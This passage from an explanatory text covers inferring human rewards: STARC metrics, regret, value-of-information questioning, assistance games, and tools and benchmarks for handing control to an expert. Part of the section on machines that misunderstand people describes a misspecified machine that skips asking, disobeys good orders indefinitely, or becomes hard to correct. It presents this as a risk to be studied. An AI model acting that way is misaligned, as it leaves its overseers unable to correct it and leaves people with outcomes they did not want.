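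Their model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with one goal and one plan. For each possible gem, it computes a plan and picks out the important steps the robot would have to perform. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how probable the instruction would be as a request for those steps. The model multiplies this by the probability of the observed movements, given by the Boltzmann formula, and applies Bayes' rule.

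The researchers compared the model with 120 people, who each watched 10 of 20 scripted scenes. Only half of the people saw the instructions. The table shows the average probability that people and the model gave to the correct gem.

| | Before any movement | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 51% | 56% | 94% |
| People, without instructions | 23% | 44% | 92% |
| Model, with instructions | 64% | 65% | 99% |
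| Model, without instructions | 25% | 55% | 98% |

The instructions helped most at the start, when there was no behaviour to go on, and made little difference by the end. The model's answers correlated closely with people's (0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without), after the researchers had adjusted its noise setting to match people's judgements. The people in this experiment were observers. The researchers wrote the instructions and produced the movements using a planning program and some manual changes, so the results do not show how well the model would infer a real team's goals.

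Treating the team as one agent removes the need to model what each member believes about the other. Ying and colleagues note that this simplification is odd, because two people who already share a plan have no need to tell each other about it. The model also cannot represent teammates who want different things. If Ben says "I'll dry" because he thinks Ana likes washing, the model will treat drying as part of a plan that suits them both.

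## Testing an inferred reward and acting on it

A model may correctly predict that Ben will dry the dishes even if it infers the wrong reason. The mistake matters once a machine acts on the inferred reward. Researchers can check a reward in several ways, but each check can miss errors, so a machine also needs a way to act while the reward is still uncertain.

### Prediction and lost value

The easiest check is to hold back some recordings, fit the reward to the rest, and see how well it predicts the held-back actions. This catches rewards that fit only chance patterns in a small sample. But it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as the two earlier fits to the ten cup trips. Those fits score equally on any set of held-back trips, even though one values avoiding a wet patch at 2.3 minutes and the other, which allows for oversights, values it at 4.3 minutes.

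A reward can also predict well and still fail when a machine optimises it. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a held-back test covers only situations like those in the recordings, whereas optimisation leads to whatever scores highest. Suppose the stairwell was closed during all the recordings, and a neural-network reward gives it a score of +3 by accident. The held-back trips won't show this error, but once the stairwell opens, the machine will carry the cups there.

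A second check measures this kind of failure directly. The researcher computes the best policy for the inferred reward and scores it under the true one. The shortfall from the best possible score is the inverse learning error, also called regret. Suppose the person's true penalty for a patch is 4.3 minutes and the learner infers 2.3. Both values favour route B, so the error is zero. If someone locks B, the machine takes A instead of C, and the error is 6.3 − 5 = 1.3 minutes.

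This check requires the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation because every test involves solving the whole planning problem. A bad result may also come from the planner rather than the inferred reward.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing the two rewards directly avoids the planning, but subtracting one set of numbers from the other gives misleading answers. In the earlier potential shaping example, where routes A and B have two legs each, the shaped reward leads to the same choices as the original. Yet the straight-line distance between the two sets of four numbers is 24.7, while the distance from the original to its exact opposite is only 7.7.

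Skalse and colleagues standardise both rewards before comparing them. Their measures, called STARC metrics, have three steps:

1. Remove the differences that never affect which policy is better. These are potential shaping and any shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its average unchanged, such as the earlier bonus of 1,000 for crossing safely and penalty of 9,000 for slipping.
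2. Divide each reward by its overall size, so that doubling every number makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to do the first step is to replace each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value of each state under that same reward for some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The result says how much better or worse an action is than that policy's average. With γ = 0.9, the two rewards for the cups become identical:

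| Leg | Original | Shaped | Either one after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first leg | −1 | −5 | −0.45 |
| A, second leg | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| B, first leg | −1 | 13 | 0.45 |
| B, second leg | −2 | −22 | 0 |

Their distance is now 0. The opposite reward has the signs reversed in the last column, and its distance is 2, the largest possible. Halving the distances gives a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the two fits to the ten trips, with patches worth 2.3 and 4.3 minutes, are 0.37 apart on the three original routes.

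Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Let J be the value of a policy under the true reward, and suppose the inferred reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch the inferred reward approves of would do substantial harm. For the two fits, the worst such switch is from a mixture of 35% B and 65% C to always taking A. The inferred reward rates both at 4.3 minutes. If a patch really costs 4.3 minutes, the switch costs the person 2 minutes a trip, or 61% of the gap between the best and worst routes.

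In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, distances from a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an older measure that ignores how actions change the world. Both correlations depend on the details of the metric. A different way of measuring size and distance raised STARC's to 0.873, while another choice lowered EPIC's to 0.052. Distances estimated from samples can also be inaccurate. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped copy was 0.90 when the true distance was 0, although the method still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

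Like regret, the distance to the true reward can't be measured for a real person, because the true reward is unknown. A designer can still measure the distance between rewards inferred by different methods or from different halves of the data. If two of these rewards are far apart, at least one is wrong, but they may be close only because they share a mistake.

### Changing the building or the model of the person

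A STARC distance also applies only to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. To test whether a reward will transfer, the designer can change the environment, predict what the person will do there, and watch. The remaining candidate rewards must predict different behaviour after the change. Locking route B is a useful test because the most likely route then differs between the two fits, whereas locking C wouldn't distinguish them because both predict mostly B.

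Even then, the person who overlooks some patches will sometimes take A, so one trip isn't conclusive. A reward that passes one test may also fail after a different change, such as grit on the floor that makes slipping less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of someone who always picks the worst route showed that a completely wrong pair of goal and planner can pass every test of this kind.

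The remaining check is to refit the reward under another behavioural model. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and their sensitivity theorems show how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. The designer can fit the same trips with models of random errors, occasional oversights and short-sighted planning, then compare the best route under each fit. Every fit so far favours B in the original building, so the machine can take B without knowing which model is right. When B is locked, the fits disagree, which is a reason to collect more evidence or ask the person. Agreement is reassuring only if the models don't all share the same omission. For example, if they all leave out the view along route B, they will all explain the trips wrongly, even if they agree.

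### Acting on several possible rewards

After these checks, several rewards often remain plausible. The machine can act on the most probable one, or keep the whole distribution and choose the action with the highest average reward across it. Suppose a new route takes 1 minute but crosses one wet patch, while the quickest dry route takes 3 minutes. By the machine's estimate, crossing a patch is as bad for the person as either 1.5 or 4 extra minutes of travel, with equal probability.

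| | Patch costs 1.5 | Patch costs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New route | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Dry route | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Better route, if the cost is known | 2.5 | 3 | 2.75 |

The dry route is better on average. A machine that kept a single reward would have to break the tie between 1.5 and 4, and if it chose 1.5, it would take the new route.

The two approaches can disagree even without a tie. In the earlier Bayesian example, the ten trips left a 76% probability that a patch costs 1.5 minutes and a 24% probability that it costs 4. The new route is better under the most probable reward, but its average cost is 0.76×2.5 + 0.24×5 = 3.1 minutes, which makes the dry route slightly better on average. The new route has the lower average cost only when the probability of the higher patch cost is below 20%.

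Acting on the average assumes that the candidate rewards share a unit. Here both are measured in minutes. Multiplying every number in one of them by ten would not change the choices it predicts from a perfect chooser, but it would make that candidate dominate the average.

### When a question is worth asking

If the machine could find out how bad the new route is before setting off, it would take that route half the time and the dry route otherwise, for an average of 2.75 minutes. Without the answer, its best option comes to 3 minutes. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds. The machine should ask if asking takes the person 10 seconds, but use the dry route if it takes 20. If the same answer will settle the route for the next hundred trips, it is worth 25 minutes.

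The value of asking depends on the decision as well as on how unsure the machine is.

| Probability that a patch costs 4 | Value of a true answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 minutes |
| 20% | 0.40 minutes |
| 50% | 0.25 minutes |
| 90% | 0.05 minutes |

Uncertainty is greatest when the chance of 4 is 50%, but a question is most valuable when that chance is 20%, where the two routes tie. Answers can also be wrong, which makes them less valuable. Starting from 50%, an answer that is right 90% of the time is worth only 0.125 minutes. An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because hearing "1.5" would still leave a 20% chance of 4, and the new route would be no better than the dry one.

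*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to assistants built on language models. Given an unclear request, its method, REVOIR, has a language model list a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the scores, and estimates how good the best response would then be. It subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question, and asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting immediately.

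The method also accounts for what the assistant can learn from being corrected. Suppose the person with the cups can call the assistant back from the new route before it reaches the patch, and that doing so adds 0.1 minutes. Trying the new route then averages 2.8 minutes, because the person has to call only half the time. Asking first adds 0.1 minutes every time, so it averages 2.85 minutes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points.

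On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but needed more questions than REVOIR itself. When users could correct an answer afterwards, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to think. However, language models played all the users in these tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

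### Assistance games

So far, the person has only answered when asked. A person who knows that a machine is learning may also change how they act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who both act in the same environment. They receive the same reward,

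R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the machine's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. Both players know how probable each θ was at the start, and both see the state and each other's actions. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

The machine's fixed goal is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt the inferred reward as its own. If a robot sees that someone wants coffee every morning, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

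In principle, planning for both players reduces to a partially observable MDP, a problem in which a single planner cannot see the whole state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering the whole history. The reduced problem is still very hard to solve when there are many possible goals.

They also proved that the person may do best by teaching the robot instead of acting as if alone. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

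Suppose θ = 0.49. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If they do the same when working with the robot, it infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If they make one of each item instead, those are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less and the robot's is worth 4.1 more. The combined total is 92(1 − θ) if the person makes two staples, 92θ if they make two paperclips, and 51 if they make one of each. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

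Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a grid task with 500 random reward functions. A simulated person first steered a robot, which inferred the reward by maximum entropy IRL and then acted alone from a random position. A standard demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to make the demonstration's feature totals resemble those of the true reward, and might visit two good areas.

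Teaching led to better results on all three measures: the robot's regret, the difference in predicted behaviour and the raw distance between rewards. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, which is another reason not to rely on a single check. The robot learned best when it assumed that the demonstrator made a moderate amount of error. If it expected perfect behaviour, too many rewards predicted the same path for it to tell them apart, and if it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. The test did not show whether real people teach this way.

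### When the machine misunderstands the person

Assistance games are attractive for safety mainly because they give an uncertain machine a reason to accept supervision, since the person has information it lacks. The main objection is that this reason depends on the machine's model of the person being right. Suppose the machine assigns a 1% probability to a patch being as bad as 4 extra minutes of travel. It values the person's answer at 0.02 minutes, about one second, so it will not ask. If the patch really is that bad, the machine will keep taking the wrong route.

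Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine an incentive to seek supervision. But if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about, the machine may disobey good orders indefinitely. Teaching has a similar weakness. In one task, a person and a robot that share a signalling code can do as well as possible, but if the robot interprets the signals using a different code, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

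A machine that doesn't expect to be taught can also be hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with four toy blocks, two of them already stacked. A person adds the third block and a robot adds the fourth. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially gives the wide shape a 30% probability and assumes that the person acts as if alone.

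If the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises from 30% to only 2×0.3 / (1 + 0.3) = 46%, because someone who wants the tall shape would do the same half the time. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape from the side, so the person cannot get the wide shape with either first move.

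In reply, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects the person to foresee how it will respond. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, so a block at the side clearly signals the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move. They proved that this works in every game where the person can signal each goal without losing anything, and that the calculation takes no longer than planning with a known goal.

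The robot now depends instead on the person signalling deliberately. Someone who wants the tall shape but doesn't think about signalling will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is still easier to control, because every shape is within the person's reach. That is an advantage for someone who knows the convention or can discover it.

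Earlier work on teaching also assumed that the person knows exactly what the robot currently believes. Li, Shi and colleagues drop this assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their simulated person keeps many guesses about the robot's beliefs and gives more weight to those that predict its actions. The method still assumes that the person chooses fairly reliably, because the robot can't learn what the person wants from random actions.

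### Scaling up assistance

Another reply is to learn the model of the person from data. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. This assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, because each of 1,100 positions can hold one of ten types of block, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20 possible goals.

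A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

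The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of their behaviour. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up, and on its own it finished about 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. With planning added, the cloned policy predicted actions slightly less well, but it finished 91% of a house and generally produced better assistants. The table shows how this simulated person did with different assistants.

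| Assistant | Person's actions | House finished | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. Players liked how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two blocks of something it had built wrong, it removed the rest. The result is good evidence that a learned model of people can be accurate enough to be useful. But the researchers could show players a definite plan for the house, and people often have no such plan for what they want.

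Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked what an efficient method can guarantee when the game repeats many times and the person's preference may change between rounds. The number of joint strategies grows quickly, reaching 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, with only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player.

They gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant has time to adapt.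 It also requires the assistant to see the reward after each round, which a real assistant often would not.

### When to hand over control

A machine may correctly infer what someone wants and still be unable to do it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well a program decides when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. A novice program first masters some training tasks without help. It then faces unfamiliar versions, such as larger mazes or harder game levels, with an expert available to take over. Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty, and the score combines results over a range of penalties from zero to the average reward per step.

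The novice has never worked with the expert, so the designer needs another way to choose a rule for handing over. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation by training a weaker novice on only a few tasks and using the original novice as the expert. In most environments, the rules they chose this way did nearly as well as rules chosen with full knowledge of the real test.

One study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including rules that hand over control when the novice is unsure of its next action or when the situation looks unfamiliar. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The rules were too simple, since a more flexible rule trained directly on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments.

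A novice's confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to when it needs help. The experts in the benchmark were also programs, and the penalty for each step of help stayed the same throughout a task, but a person may find the tenth question of the morning much more annoying than the first.
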